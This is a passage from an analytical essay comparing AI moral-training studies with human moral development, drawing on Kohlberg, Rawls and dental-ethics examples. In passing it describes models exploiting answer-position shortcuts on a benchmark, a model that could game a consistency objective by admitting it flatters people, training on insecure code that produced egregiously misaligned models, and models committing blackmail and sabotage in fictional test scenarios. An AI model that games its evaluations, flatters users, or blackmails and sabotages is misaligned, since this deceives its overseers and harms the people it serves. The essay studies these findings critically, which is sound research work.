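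The formula exaggerates differences, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. With the formula's "temperature" setting at 0.1, a model that matched the utilitarian answers in 70% of cases and each of the other theories in 30% would also score about 0.96. An and Du also reported the best score each copy reached on the test cases during training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its final score would be lower than the one reported.

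The copies may have learned a shortcut much simpler than a theory. Across all 680 scenarios, the first option was the deontological choice in 74.7% and the utilitarian choice in 58.5%, a difference of about 110 scenarios. This difference can come only from the 171 scenarios where the theories disagree, so the utilitarian answer must be the second option in at least 110 of them, or 64%. Unless the options were shuffled, a model could do fairly well by always choosing the second one. A slightly better shortcut would be to choose whichever act breaks a rule.

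The reward for vocabulary encourages the model to sound utilitarian, but the scoring doesn't check whether its choice follows from its reasons. An and Du report no run that rewarded the choice alone, so we can't tell whether the reasoning helped. They do show that a pattern of choices can carry over to new dilemmas.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) makes such shortcuts harder by pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles. A habitual answer would often be wrong, so the model has to read the principles. The researchers report that this ability extends to principles and subjects that were not in its training. If so, a model can get better at applying principles in general without adopting any of them, which fits Günther's separation of norms from their application. But this task is easier than the blackmail test, because the model is shown the principles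 when it answers.

### From cases back to principles

The co-development claim also requires that judgements about cases improve a person's principles. Two studies from 2026 examine closely related questions, but neither tests this.

*Self-CTRL* (2026), the closer of the two, trained models to make the principles they report agree with how they respond to requests. One version changed the stated principles, another changed the behaviour, and a third changed both. Agreement improved in all three, including in two categories of request left out of training. However, a principle changed to fit behaviour is only a more accurate self-description. A model that flatters people could satisfy this kind of training by reporting that it flatters them. The dentist, by contrast, revised her idea of consent because she saw from a case that it was inadequate.

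*Beyond Preferences* (2026) generated constitutions from human input and trained Mistral-7B, another small model, to follow them. The model took no part in forming these principles. Similarly, Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution as it learns more and then trains models on the result, so the company does much of the adjusting that Rawls expected one person to do. The constitution also limits what a model's own judgement may change in one area: Claude should not undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning".

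The clearest sign that cases alone can change something general in a model is a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, recounted in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. Training models to write insecure computer code made them egregiously misaligned, even though the training data contained only examples and no bad principles. A constructive version of this experiment could train a model on sound verdicts about informed consent, with no reasons given, and then ask it what consent is for. If its answer improved, and it also judged cases about confidentiality better, then training on cases would have improved its principles.

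### Why models are poor stand-ins for children

Even a perfect result of that kind would not show that people learn this way. A person reading eight hours a day would need about five years to read 300 million tokens. The model had also been trained beforehand on a vast amount of human writing, including arguments against blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues were therefore changing how it used ideas it already had, whereas the boys Kohlberg studied were still forming their moral ideas.

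Language models also learn in a different order from children. A model is trained on Kant's writing before it has its first conversation as an assistant. A child hears "don't hit your sister" years before anyone mentions a universal principle, and learns from the sister's reaction as well as from the words.

The studies also measured different things. Kutasov and colleagues counted acts of blackmail and sabotage in fictional scenarios, while Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave and Rest scored the reasons they preferred. A model's misconduct rate could fall without any change in its P score.

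In the experiments' most useful comparison, both sets of examples showed the right choice, but the set with fuller reasons reduced misconduct far more. A dental school could try a similar comparison by giving two groups of students the same cases and correct answers, explaining the reasons to only one group, and then testing both on problems the course had not covered.
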